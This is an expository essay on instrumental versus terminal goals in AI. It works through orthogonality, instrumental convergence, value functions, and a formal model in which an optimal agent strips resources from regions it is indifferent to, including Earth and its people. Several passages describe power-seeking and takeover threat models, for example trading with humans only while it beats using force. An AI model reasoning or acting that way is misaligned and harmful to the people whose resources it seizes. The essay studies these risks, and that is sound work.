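# Whether an AI must care about copper, factories or land in order to use them skillfully

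## What it means to care about copper and what it means to use it

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence disagree about whether an AI system would take any interest in physical things such as metal, land and factories. The idea can seem odd, because present systems deal mostly in text, images and code. Others reply that a system could want a mine without caring about mines. If its plans need more computers, they also need more metal, and a clever system can work that out. The dispute depends on the difference between caring about a thing for its own sake and using it to get something else. Philosophers have long discussed that difference, and decision theory and machine learning express it mathematically.

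In *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that an AI would use physical resources because they are useful, even if it didn't care about them for their own sake. The page is on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. They first deny that there is any digital realm apart from physical infrastructure, then use humans as an example. Human intelligence evolved mostly above ground, and people have few built-in drives aimed specifically at what lies a hundred meters down, but they dig giant pit mines because they want many things that need metal. They live near the Earth's surface but put satellites into space to carry internet data. They don't eat silage, which is fermented grass, but they make a great deal of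 it to feed the cattle they eat. No human emotion evolved to suit factories, since there were none, yet people make plastic in chemical plants and turn it into spoons in other factories, when all they wanted to begin with was dinner.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that what people value intrinsically is only "a thin skin stretched over a much larger world". People use the rest, often with great skill, without loving it or living in it. An AI, they argue, could use the whole physical world in the same way. Whether or not it ends up caring about matter itself, matter and energy would give it more computing hardware, cooling for its processors, and probes to fetch more matter and energy.

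Computing depends on mined metal. According to the International Monetary Fund's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025), data centers could use more than 500,000 metric tons of copper a year by 2030, along with 75,000 tons of silicon. These figures show that an AI system would have a use for copper, but they are not evidence that any AI system seeks it, because people place the orders.

The human examples show only that people don't need a specific liking for ore, silage or a plastics plant in order to use it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that people lack drives pointed *uniquely* at deep rock, which leaves room for broader ones, such as an evolved attachment to land and possessions. Nick Bostrom observes in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that people accumulate much of their wealth to gain status, mates, friends and influence, and a mine owner may well be doing the same.

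### Ends, means and scores

*Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a companion page by Yudkowsky and Soares, defines a terminal goal as something an agent cares about for its own sake, as people care about fun or delicious food. An instrumental goal is something the agent pursues because it helps bring about something else. For example, people manufacture plastic because it is useful, without any deep love of making it. An "agent" here is anything that chooses actions based on their consequences, and "caring" implies nothing about feelings. An agent that cares about copper directly has copper as a terminal goal.

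A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) has a small worked case. Someone's sister has pneumonia. His utility function gives 1 to the outcome in which she lives and 0 to the outcome in which she dies. He believes that she has a 0.9 chance of living if he gives her penicillin and a 0.3 chance if he does not. To find the expected utility of an action, he multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability given that action, and adds up the products:

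- giving penicillin: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- withholding it: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

So he gives her the penicillin, even though his utility function has no term for it. He values the drug only because of the probabilities he assigns to its effects. If he came to believe it would kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. The same reasoning applies to copper.

### Orthogonality and convergence

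Much of the later debate starts from two theses that Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, set out in the same paper. One, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal ("final" is his word for terminal). Intelligence here means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. One of his imaginary agents wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. He allows some exceptions: a system with very little intelligence may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also warns in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, not how easily engineers could give a superintelligent agent whichever goal they liked. The thesis allows for a superb mining engineer with no terminal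 interest in copper, as well as one whose only terminal interest is copper.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different terminal goals will find many of the same means useful, including resources. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with three deliberately unrealistic goals: calculating digits of pi, filling the universe with diamond, and keeping a reward button pushed. Factories help with all three because they can make computers, diamonds, or walls and weapons to guard the button. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that factories don't help with every possible goal. Bostrom considers an agent that cares only about one small volume of space, such as its home planet. It would still have reason to harvest matter from outside to build computers that work out the best use of that space, and defenses to protect it. He expects this reason to be weaker where an agent can't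 easily get resources or where rivals have already taken them.

Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) presented the idea earlier, using "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom found the word unhelpful because it suggests an inner tug like those people feel. He points out that one would not normally say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, though most have good reason to do it. Copper is a similar case, since the thesis predicts that many agents will try to acquire it but does not predict whether any of them will enjoy it.

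Philosophers have since asked how much follows from convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes two claims that Bostrom had joined with the word "implying": that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue them. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He counts a goal as convergent if a rational agent with randomly generated terminal goals would more likely than not pursue it, and he finds at least some truth in the claim that power is such a goal. But he also proves that in many situations an agent's options can't be ranked by power, so predicting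 its choice would require knowing something about its terminal goals. Both papers address whether an agent will seek power and how far it will go, and neither answer requires the agent to care about copper.

### Reward and value from ore to result

Machine learning researchers have other terms for ends and means. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. The reward function is the rule that scores states or actions during this training. The value function gives the total future reward that the agent can expect from a given state, so a state can have high value but no reward of its own. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses reward to express terminal goals and value to express instrumental ones.

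Take an agent that is after the result of a long calculation. It starts with copper ore, makes wire from the ore, builds a computer with the wire, and runs the computer to get the result. Reaching the result pays 1, and nothing else pays anything. Each step of delay multiplies a future payment by 0.9, which is a common way of making sooner count for more than later. The value of a state *s* is then

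V(*s*) = *r* + 0.9 × V(*s′*)

where *r* is the payment on the next step and *s′* is the state to which that step leads. From the computer, the next step brings the payment, so the computer's value is 1. The wire stands one step further back, and its value is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. For the ore the sum is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

| State | Reward for reaching it | Value while ore can become wire | Value once it cannot |
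|---|---|---|---|
| Ore | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Wire | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Computer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Result | 1 | 0 | 0 |

(The result has a value of 0 because value counts only what is still to come, and after the result nothing is.)

An agent that acts on these numbers will choose a truckload of ore over an empty truck, as if it wanted ore. Suppose the only plant that can make wire from ore burns down, and nothing can replace it. The ore's value drops to 0, while wire already in the warehouse keeps its value of 0.9. Every entry in the reward function is the same as before the fire. If the agent had cared about copper directly, its reward function would also have had a positive entry for ore, say 0.1, and that 0.1 would have remained after the fire.

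This distinction is harder to see in real learning systems, because they have to estimate values from experience. An agent that learned the value 0.81 through long practice may keep gathering ore after the fire, until new experience or reasoning corrects its estimate. During that time, an observer could easily mistake it for an agent that likes copper.

A choice doesn't always show why someone made it. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that watches a woman named Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, the assistant would serve her better by finding a healthier ice cream than by cooking more vegetables.

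### Three questions about one agent

People who argue over whether an AI must care about resources are often answering different questions. One of these questions is whether an agent can use a resource well without wanting it for its own sake. A single clear example would show that it can, and Yudkowsky and Soares offer silage and plastic spoons as examples. If the answer were no, that would be somewhat reassuring, because a system indifferent to matter would also be bad at acquiring it.

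One success by an agent that uses a resource without wanting it doesn't show whether that agent is less efficient than one that does want the resource. That requires comparing the two. Whenever copper comes up, an agent with no liking for it has to spend time tracing the path from copper to the result, or remember having traced it. An agent with a built-in taste for copper skips this work but does worse when copper stops being useful, because it still wants it. Marklund and colleagues note that rewarding means as well as ends can speed up learning, and that evolutionary biologists often use this to explain why desires for food and play seem hardwired. So the answer may differ between an ideal planner and a bounded agent, meaning one with limited time, memory, foresight or experience.

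No theorem about ideal agents can establish what actual training methods produce. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on the discussion site LessWrong, presents its thesis as a logical property of the large space of possible agents and explicitly makes no prediction about any particular research lab. Training might produce AIs that care about copper for its own sake even if using it skillfully doesn't require that.

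Researchers also disagree about how reward relates to what a trained system wants. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the same site, distinguishes the states an agent's learned policy leads it to pursue from the measure of success its reward function supplies. Alex Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), argues that reward shapes an agent's habits of thought without becoming the main thing the agent wants. A system rewarded for picking up trash may learn to recognize and seek trash without taking any interest in the reward itself. One participant in the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target?* objected that no general rule holds, because the outcome depends on the details of the system and its environment. On either view, nobody can infer an agent's terminal goals from its reward function alone, so the 0 beside ore in the table does not guarantee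 that an agent trained on it would be indifferent to ore.

### Knowledge of copper and concern for copper

Using copper skillfully requires knowledge of copper. An agent that cannot tell rich ore from poor, or does not know how ore becomes wire, will run a mine badly whatever it wants. In the worked chain, this knowledge covers which step leads to which and how long each one takes. Caring about copper would be a positive entry beside ore in the reward column, and the dispute is over whether skillful use requires that entry.

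The separation is an old idea. David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom draws on Hume for support, though he adds that orthogonality could hold even if Hume were wrong. He also uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man prefers agony on a future Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but Bostrom argues that the man could still be an excellent planner, because his indifference doesn't stop him from knowing what pain on a Tuesday is like.

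Copper is in one respect a harder case than Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He already knows what pain is like, whereas an agent has to learn about ore, perhaps over years in which nothing it learns brings any reward. Bostrom expects agents to value many kinds of information as a means, so an agent that wants a result requiring copper has the same sort of reason to study metallurgy as it has to buy wire. But an agent with limited foresight might not see that reason early enough to act on it.

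## The case that skillful use needs no liking for the thing used

Some critics of the orthogonality thesis doubt that an agent would be good at getting resources unless it wanted them for their own sake. They expect such an agent to beat one that wants resources only as a means to something else. If they are right, the agents that succeed in the real world will be those that value resources for their own sake. The fullest reply is *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. Yudkowsky and others last edited the entry in 2017. "Tractable" refers to how much computation an agent needs to find good ways of reaching a goal.

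### From paperclips down to rails

The example is an agent that wants only paperclips. Its utility function, *U*₀, counts the paperclips in the universe over the whole of history. To score well, the agent works out a chain of subgoals, each serving the one before. These are some of the links, with Yudkowsky's numbering:

- *W*₁: get matter under control
- *W*₂: explore the universe to find matter
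- *W*₃: build interstellar probes
- *W*₁₀: gather all the materials for one probe in one place
- *W*₂₀: lay the next 20 sets of rails for the cart that carries the titanium
- *W*₂₅: move the left controller upward

A real plan would branch, but he pretends for simplicity that each goal has only one subgoal.

Every link has a condition. In full, *W*₁ is "get matter under control in a way that still lets me make paperclips with it". Yudkowsky writes the version without the condition as *W*₁′. Sealing a ton of iron in a vault that nobody can ever reopen would satisfy *W*₁′, since no rival could take the iron, but it would not satisfy *W*₁. Further down the chain, the rails can't run through the hall where the probe will stand or use up the titanium that the cart is meant to carry. An agent that let its subgoals interfere with each other like this would fail at almost anything. In Yudkowsky's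 view, it couldn't win a game of Go, build a factory, or even walk across a room without tangling its limbs.

An efficient agent can plan the track mostly without thinking about paperclips, because the right spacing of the rails depends on the cart and its load, and hardly at all on what the titanium is for. It needs to consider the goals the track serves only when its options include something with large, distant effects. Yudkowsky's example is laying track by building an independent superintelligence whose only goal is to lay track. That system would lay excellent track, but it would presumably try to use the titanium for more track.

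Now suppose the agent's top goal is to acquire and hoard resources. It still needs probes and the titanium in one place, and its rails still can't block the hall. As a crude count, the movement of the left controller has 25 goals above it in the paperclip plan (paperclips and *W*₁ to *W*₂₄). The hoarder's plan has only 24, because control of matter is itself the top goal, so the hoarder makes 4% fewer checks. Some checks take more work than others, so the 4% is only an illustration, but it shows why Yudkowsky expects so little difference. Most of the thinking goes into how to build any kind of interstellar probe, which both agents have to work out.

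Some terminal goals would need more checking than making paperclips does. An agent that wanted a universe full of happy people might have to make sure, at every level of its plan, that none of the computations it was running was itself a sentient being. Yudkowsky supposes, for the sake of argument, that such checks could add perhaps 5% to the computation required. He thinks this is harmless because the agent can simply do the extra computation. If the agent needs a subordinate system to run its mines, it could use 5% less computation by building one that only wants to hoard metal, but that system would never hand the metal over.

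Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, questioned this confidence in the comments on Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*. Yudkowsky had suggested counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximizer could think 95% as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources, and have about equal technology. Christiano thought 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high, even if the efficiency standard dropped to 50%. One of his worries was that a powerful agent may contain many internal processes, some of which are mainly good at spreading themselves. An agent with a definite goal might have to work constantly to restrain these processes, while an agent that only wanted more influence could let them spread.

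He also estimated the effect of a small handicap. Suppose two projects race, and the more productive one takes over the world. If each project's productivity varies at random by roughly a factor of two, a project with a 5% disadvantage still wins about 48% of the time. Christiano called that kind of loss "regrettable but far from catastrophic". The handicap matters more with additional rivals or in a longer race, where luck averages out, and these are the conditions that people who argue from natural selection have in mind. He was more worried about whether the handicap would be as small as 5%, writing that it is easy to argue sloppily that one approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when the true figure is 0.0001%.

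### Plane tickets and pawns

Airplane passengers buy tickets because they want to go somewhere and expect a ticket to get them there. *Instrumental convergence* uses this example to show what is wrong with inferring a drive from a useful action. The fact that every passenger has a ticket doesn't show that they all enjoy buying tickets, or that any of them would probably buy another if offered one. As with the penicillin, a passenger's utility function needs no term for the ticket.

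A good chess program plays whichever move gives it the best chance of eventual checkmate. Usually that move keeps its pawns safe, but when sacrificing a pawn offers a better chance, the program sacrifices it. An observer who notices that the program seldom throws pawns away might decide that it must have a drive to protect them, since otherwise it would have lost them all long ago. The observer would then wrongly predict that the program won't give up a pawn even to achieve checkmate.

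Caring about a pawn for its own sake either leaves a chess player's move unchanged or makes it worse. Suppose a player has a 60% chance of winning if it keeps a pawn and a 75% chance if it gives the pawn up. A player that cares only about winning gives it up. If the player also values keeping the pawn as much as a 20-point improvement in its chance of winning, keeping the pawn scores 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80, against 0.75 for the sacrifice, so the player keeps it and wins less often. If the attachment is worth only 10 points, keeping the pawn scores 0.70 and the player still gives it up.

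That conclusion depends on the player estimating its chances correctly. Traditional chess programs gave each pawn a fixed number of points as a rough substitute for the chance of winning, because they couldn't search all the way to the end of the game. Yudkowsky grants that agents will miss some subtleties for lack of computing power. He thinks the gap between *W*₁ and *W*₁′ isn't one of them, since an agent that reasons at least as well as a human can distinguish metal it can turn into paperclips from metal it can't. He adds that chess programmers haven't gotten the best results from programs in which separate parts bid for moves, with one part protecting the queen whatever the sacrifice and another holding the center.

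An extra term for resources could harm a paperclip maker in the same way, by leading it to keep metal that it should bend into clips. Marklund and colleagues describe a similar failure in an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. The agent had learned its reward function rather than receiving it from the game, and that function rewarded standing at the top of the ladder because success usually followed from there. The trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

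### Digging without curiosity

Knowledge is a resource too, and Soares's *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* argues that an agent can pursue it without being curious. People find this harder to believe of knowledge than of other resources. They suppose that an AI with no curiosity would never investigate anything unless it already knew that the answer would be useful. An agent that wants to learn a lot about the world has to notice when something surprises it and keep looking until it has an explanation. People do this out of curiosity, but Soares argues that an agent could do it for other reasons, without treating discovery as an end in itself.

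He and Yudkowsky develop the idea in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a page on their book's website. They suggest that an agent could estimate the value of information, meaning how much better it can expect to do if it finds something out. Their example is a patch of dirt that looks odd for no obvious reason. A curious person might dig there just to learn why, and find buried treasure.

Suppose the chance of a find is 2%, a find is worth 100, and digging costs 1. The expected gain from digging is

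0.02 × 100 − 1 = 1

and the gain from walking on is 0, so the agent digs. Over a hundred such patches it can expect two finds worth 200 in total, at a cost of 100. It has no need to enjoy any of this. If the chance falls to 0.5%, the expected gain is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the agent walks on.

A second agent enjoys digging, and the enjoyment is worth 0.8 to it. At a 2% chance of treasure, both agents dig, and an observer can't tell them apart. At 0.5%, the second agent scores digging at 0.5 − 1 + 0.8 = 0.3, so it digs when the first doesn't. It loses half a unit of treasure each time, on average, but doesn't regard this as a mistake, because it got the digging it wanted.

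The hard part is knowing that the chance is 2%, since nothing about the dirt indicates it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people's sense of what deserves a look comes from experience, most of it their ancestors'. A strange squawking in the bathroom makes a person very curious, a discolored patch of ground makes them slightly curious, and nobody wonders in the morning why their hand is still attached to their wrist. An agent could study past cases in which curiosity paid off and form a general idea of information that turns out to be useful for reasons nobody foresaw. It could then adopt a policy, such as always checking the squawking but digging up discolored ground only when digging takes little effort, and adjust the policy as results come in. The textbook formula for the value of information is narrower, since it adds up the benefits of particular answers.

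Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that human curiosity is especially good at leading people to useful knowledge. For a long time people were content to explain lightning by the anger of Thor, and students today often find the mathematical explanation dull, although it is far more useful. Curiosity also draws people into puzzle games that teach them nothing they need. An agent that already sets aside time to investigate anomalies would have little reason to acquire a liking for them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare acquiring one to taking a drug that makes you feel delighted whenever you open a car door. The drug wouldn't help you buy groceries, and you might end up opening and closing the door without ever getting into the car.

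Yudkowsky and Soares treat boredom in the same way, arguing that an agent can find better options without ever getting bored. In the standard textbook problem, an agent faces a row of levers that pay out different amounts and doesn't have time to try them all. It does best by testing some of them to learn how much the payouts vary, then pulling one good lever until time runs out. Similarly, they imagine a superintelligence that wants tasty cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying every plausible recipe, then use everything else it could reach to make the best one forever. A person would find that unbearable, but the agent would not have overlooked anything it cares about.

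Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* has a more general reply to people who expect a paperclip maximizer to neglect science. Suppose a critic says that the agent would study only paperclips, ignore electromagnetism, and fall behind. The critic is claiming to know a better way of making paperclips than the agent does. If the critic can see that electromagnetism would help, an agent that understands at least as much can see it too. This reply works well when the agent is a superintelligence, but not when it understands less than its critic and could miss what the critic sees, as a beginner at chess often misses good moves.

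Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence would most likely explore by calculation, but they don't claim that every AI will. They allow that language models may end up valuing some means as ends, as humans did.

### When liking shows

If the wire plant burned down, an agent that used copper only for wire would stop wanting the ore, while an agent that liked copper would still want it. Similarly, Yudkowsky observes in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that people don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know the chocolate is gone.

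Another test of skillful use is whether an agent switches to a better substitute. *Instrumental convergence* points out that a specific way of getting resources, such as mining them with pickaxes, is much more likely to have a better alternative than resource acquisition in general. Copper is likewise one specific way to carry electric current. An agent that wants current to reach its computers will switch to aluminum if aluminum becomes the better buy, while an agent that likes copper will pay extra to keep using it. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer wouldn't tear down a working paperclip factory for its metal, at least until the factory had made all the clips it was going to make, because the metal is more useful to it as a factory.

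Terminal and instrumental values also add up differently. According to Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, a terminal value counts regardless of what happens later, but a sum of instrumental values may count the same good more than once. The values of the ore, the wire and the computer in the earlier chain add up to 2.71, though the chain produces only one final result, worth 1.

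Actual minds may not separate instrumental goals from terminal ones so neatly. An experienced Go player's sense of which moves are elegant feels like taste, but it changes as the player learns which elegant moves lose. The player wouldn't drop this sense as easily as a plan to go to the supermarket, but it is less fixed than a terminal goal.

### The baker and the restaurant

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who also work on AI alignment, drew a more hopeful conclusion in 2025 from the conditions that come with instrumental goals. They imagine a person whose only goal is to bake one chocolate cake. The baker doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But if there is no cocoa powder in the cupboard, getting some becomes an instrumental goal, and the cocoa will be useless if the baker smashes the eggs in the rush to the shop or comes home to a melted oven. The baker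 therefore has to get the cocoa without spoiling anything else the cake requires.

More limits apply when the baker works in a restaurant and cares only about its long-term success. The next customer could order anything, so the baker avoids wasting ingredients or breaking tools that another dish might need. The baker also puts the eggs back where the other chefs will look for them. Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for nearly every dish, so the baker has reason to keep them available to everybody, whereas someone whose terminal goal was a single cake would have reason to grab all three. The baker even has reason to wipe down a counter for a colleague.

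Wentworth and Lorell then ask whether an AI needs a terminal goal at all, or whether its top-level goals could be of the same kind as the chef's. Such a system would avoid interfering with the subgoals that most agents share, and would make its own behavior easy for others to predict and inspect. They think this would make it corrigible, meaning that it would let people correct it. They offer this as a research idea and suggest training a system alongside many others on shared tasks to see what happens.

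The built-in limits protect only what serves the agent's own end. Wentworth and Lorell say that the chef might be willing to harm a taxi driver in another city. An agent that used copper to make paperclips would look after its mine and avoid wasting ore, but the same limits would give it no reason to leave copper in the ground for people's houses. Wentworth and Lorell hope to extend the protection by removing the terminal goal, since people's subgoals would then count along with the rest. But when two of those subgoals compete for the same copper, the system still needs some way to choose between them, and it isn't clear where that would come from without a higher goal.

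### Agents that can't plan the whole route

Nearly all of this reasoning is about an agent that can follow a long chain of causes and tell how each link affects the end result. *Instrumental convergence* says that an agent won't automatically see more computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that programs like it achieve more on better hardware. The article judged that the machine learning systems of 2016 fell well short of this. Systems have changed a great deal since then, but the argument still applies only to agents with that understanding.

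Mathematical work on ideal agents doesn't settle how much planning ability an agent needs to use things skillfully without liking them. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* refers to exact formulas for agents that can pursue any goal, but those agents are larger than the environments they act in. More realistic designs existed by early 2017, but their computing time still grew roughly as a double exponential (an exponential of an exponential) in the size of the statements they reasoned about. Christiano accepted that unbounded agents can probably have any goal, but objected that efficiency is a separate question. An agent that can plan only two steps ahead might do better if it liked ore.

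An AI might also do well with neither liking nor calculation. The writer Gwern Branwen made this case in a comment on Soares's post, later republished as *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*. In Gwern's view, training produces whatever capabilities raise reward in a given environment. An agent may learn to use memory if memory would help, but it won't learn to explore if it can succeed without exploring. Curiosity helps only when the world contains some surprises, though not so many that learning is hopeless, and when the agent remembers what it finds and lives long enough to use it.

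Gwern's main example is play. Kittens play because they have to learn to hunt before they depend on hunting for food, and no one can copy an adult cat's brain into their heads. A robot cat wouldn't have that problem, because its makers could load a trained network into each new body and let it adjust in seconds or minutes. Robots could also explore very effectively as a group without being individually curious. If a thousand of them pooled their experience, each could commit to one guess about the world and act on it until the robot succeeded or broke, and all of them would learn from the outcome.

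This supports Soares's conclusion without most of the planning that Yudkowsky's version relies on. It also makes the result depend on the training. An agent that has practiced only where odd patches of dirt are empty will not learn to dig them up, and it may later walk past treasure where a planner that could calculate whether digging was worthwhile would have stopped.

Another reader of Soares's post expected powerful AI systems to have curiosity drives by default. This reader wrote that a superintelligence could plan its way to curious behavior, but that a system must first become that capable, and adding a drive to explore to the reward signal is very effective while it is still learning. Gwern's comment lists other ways to reach that level, including recordings of human behavior, practice in simulation and random trial, but includes no experiment that compares them with a curiosity drive.

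## A mathematical model of an agent that is indifferent to a region

Whether an agent would learn to dig where digging is useful depends on its training. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) leaves learning out and models what an agent with perfect foresight would do with a part of the world it cared nothing about. Some people expected such an agent to ignore that part. The physicist Frank Tipler, for example, claimed in 2015 that resources are so plentiful that powerful machines would leave humanity alone.

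### Regions, actions and resources

The model's world consists of *n* separate regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent chooses an action for each region, and that action and the region's current state determine its next state. An action in one region can't directly change another region.

Regions affect each other only through resources. At each step, the agent divides a pool of resources among the regions, and the actions it can take in a region depend on what it has put there. An action may use up resources, return them to the pool or add new ones to it. Fuel and metal are resources, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares show how to treat a machine or a technique as one too, since it makes new actions possible. They represent space travel by giving the agent no effective actions in distant regions until it has spent the resources needed to get there.

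A strategy is a full schedule of actions and allocations. The agent scores a strategy by the state in which it finally leaves the world, adding up a separate utility for each region:

U(*s*) = U₁(*s*₁) + U₂(*s*₂) + … + Uₙ(*s*ₙ)

It then follows whichever possible strategy scores highest.

The agent is indifferent to a region *h* if its utility for *h* is the same constant, *c*, whatever state *h* is in. This constant corresponds to the reward of 0 for ore in the earlier table. The agent acts in *h* only to get resources for use elsewhere.

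Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action null if it yields no new resources. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region in which every action returns at least the resources put into it, and at least one action is not null. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with. Their example of a cheap lunch is making solar panels, which uses a lot of energy but eventually recovers it. Because the formal definition requires every step to return what it used, the panels qualify only if one time step is long enough to cover both making them and recovering the energy. A cheap lunch is compatible with a plan for the other regions if it needs only resources that those regions aren't using.

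### The three theorems

Theorem 1 gives a condition under which an agent that is indifferent to *h* might still act there. If *h* contains a cheap lunch compatible with some optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action in *h*. To prove this, take an optimal strategy that gets nothing from *h*, and replace its actions in *h* with the cheap lunch. The other regions end up as before, because the lunch uses only idle resources and returns them. The state of *h* may change, but the agent scores it as *c* either way. The total is therefore the same, so the new strategy is also optimal. If the lunch is free, it is compatible with every strategy, so the result holds whatever the agent wants elsewhere.

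Theorem 2 concerns what the agent will certainly do, and it applies when the resources are useful. Let *u* be the most utility the agent can get outside *h* without taking any resources from *h*. Let *b* be a plan for the other regions that needs extra resources, and suppose a compatible cheap lunch in *h* supplies them. If

U(*b*) > *u*

then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in *h*. The proof compares two totals. Following *b* and eating the lunch gives U(*b*) + *c*, while any strategy that takes nothing from *h* gives at most *u* + *c*, which is less.

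Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that does care about *h*. Let Δ be the difference between its utility for the best possible state of *h* and its utility for the worst. If

U(*b*) > *u* + Δ

then every optimal strategy still includes a non-null action in *h*. The proof assumes the least favorable case, in which the lunch leaves *h* in its worst state, while a strategy that takes nothing somehow leaves *h* in its best state. That difference costs the agent Δ, and it gains more than Δ elsewhere. So the agent will leave the resources of *h* alone only if Δ is at least as large as what it could gain by using them in other regions.

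Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't claim that any of this is difficult, and they expect it to look trivial to people who already find Omohundro's argument obvious. Theorems 2 and 3 establish only that the agent takes at least one resource-producing action in *h*, not that it takes all the resources there.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy world, the Bit Universe, to show how much an agent might take. Its regions are rows of bits, all the same length, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns the bit into an X. It can spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. In each time step, it can burn at most one bit and flip at most one bit per region. The agent wants 1s, and each region has a weight that determines how much a 1 there is worth to it.

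Suppose two valued regions each start as 0,0,1,1 and region *h* starts as 1,1,1,1. The agent starts with no energy. A 1 in either valued region is worth 1 to it, and a 1 in *h* is worth nothing.

If the agent leaves *h* alone, it has to get its energy from the valued regions, which have four 1s and four 0s between them. It burns two of the 0s, flips the other two, and finishes with 4 + 2 = 6 ones. Flipping three 0s would take three units of energy, so it would have to burn the last 0 and two of its 1s, and would finish with only 5 ones.

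If the agent instead burns all four bits in *h*, it gets four units of energy and flips all four 0s, finishing with 4 + 4 = 8 ones. Burning bits in *h* is a free lunch, and 8 is more than 6, so Theorem 2 applies. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also prove that in this toy world, whenever the other regions contain at least as many 0s as *h* has bits, every optimal strategy burns either all the bits in *h* or all but one.

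Now let a 1 in *h* be worth *w*. Sparing *h* scores 6 + 4*w*, and burning all of it scores 8. Burning is better when

8 > 6 + 4*w*, which means *w* < 1/2.

Theorem 3 gives the same threshold, because Δ is 4*w* here. The agent could also burn only two bits of *h*, for a score of 7 + 2*w*, but this is halfway between the other two scores, so it is never better than both. The agent therefore spares the whole region if it values a 1 in *h* at more than half a 1 elsewhere.

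The agent spares *h* only because *h* started as all 1s, the state the agent most prefers. The table shows how *h* ends up under the best strategy if it starts as 0,0,1,1 instead.

| Worth of a 1 in *h* | Result if *h* starts as 1,1,1,1 | Result if *h* starts as 0,0,1,1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | X,X,X,X | X,X,X,X |
| 0.6 | 1,1,1,1 | X,X,1,1 |
| 2 | 1,1,1,1 | 1,1,1,1 |

With *w* = 0.6 and a start of 0,0,1,1, the agent burns both 0s in *h* and one 0 in a valued region, then flips the remaining three 0s. It scores 7 + 1.2 = 8.2, against 7.2 for leaving *h* untouched and 8 for burning all of *h*. Theorem 3 doesn't predict this, since Δ is 2.4 and the most the agent could gain elsewhere is 2. The agent must care about *h* enough to pass the threshold in Theorem 3 for *h* to keep its resources, but passing the threshold doesn't guarantee that *h* keeps them.

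With *w* = 2 the agent does the reverse. It burns three 0s in the valued regions, then uses two of the three units of energy to turn the 0s in *h* into 1s. If the agent gives *h* any positive weight, an optimal strategy leaves at most one 0 there. If two 0s remained, the agent could burn one and use the energy to turn the other into a 1.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask the reader to imagine that people live in *h* and have their own preferences about it. If those people want the pattern 0,0,1,1, they lose it at every weight in the table, including the one at which the agent puts resources into their region. Researchers have proposed designs meant to make an agent leave a region alone, but giving the region more weight doesn't do that, and it helps the people there only if the agent is counting what they want.

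Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply the same reasoning to the Earth. An agent with plenty of energy elsewhere can take the energy here too, so Tipler's point about abundance doesn't show that it would leave people alone. Anyone who claims it would has to show that stripping the Earth uses more resources than it yields. They doubt this, since a square meter of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on it hold roughly another 100 million on average. In the model, the agent trades with people only as long as trade brings in more resources than it could get by force, which is their reply to writers who expect powerful machines to be ethical because trade and cooperation are advantageous.

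### What the model assumes

The agent in the model is a perfect maximizer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that this comes close to assuming it knows everything, and that their results don't show when a limited agent would start to behave this way. They are confident only that a powerful system roughly maximizing utility would probably strip a region if it could work out how.

The agent uses *h* perfectly because it is perfect at everything by definition. Like other results about ideal agents, the theorems therefore can't show whether a beginner indifferent to ore would learn to mine it well. They do show that an agent can have a compelling motive to use something it is indifferent to.

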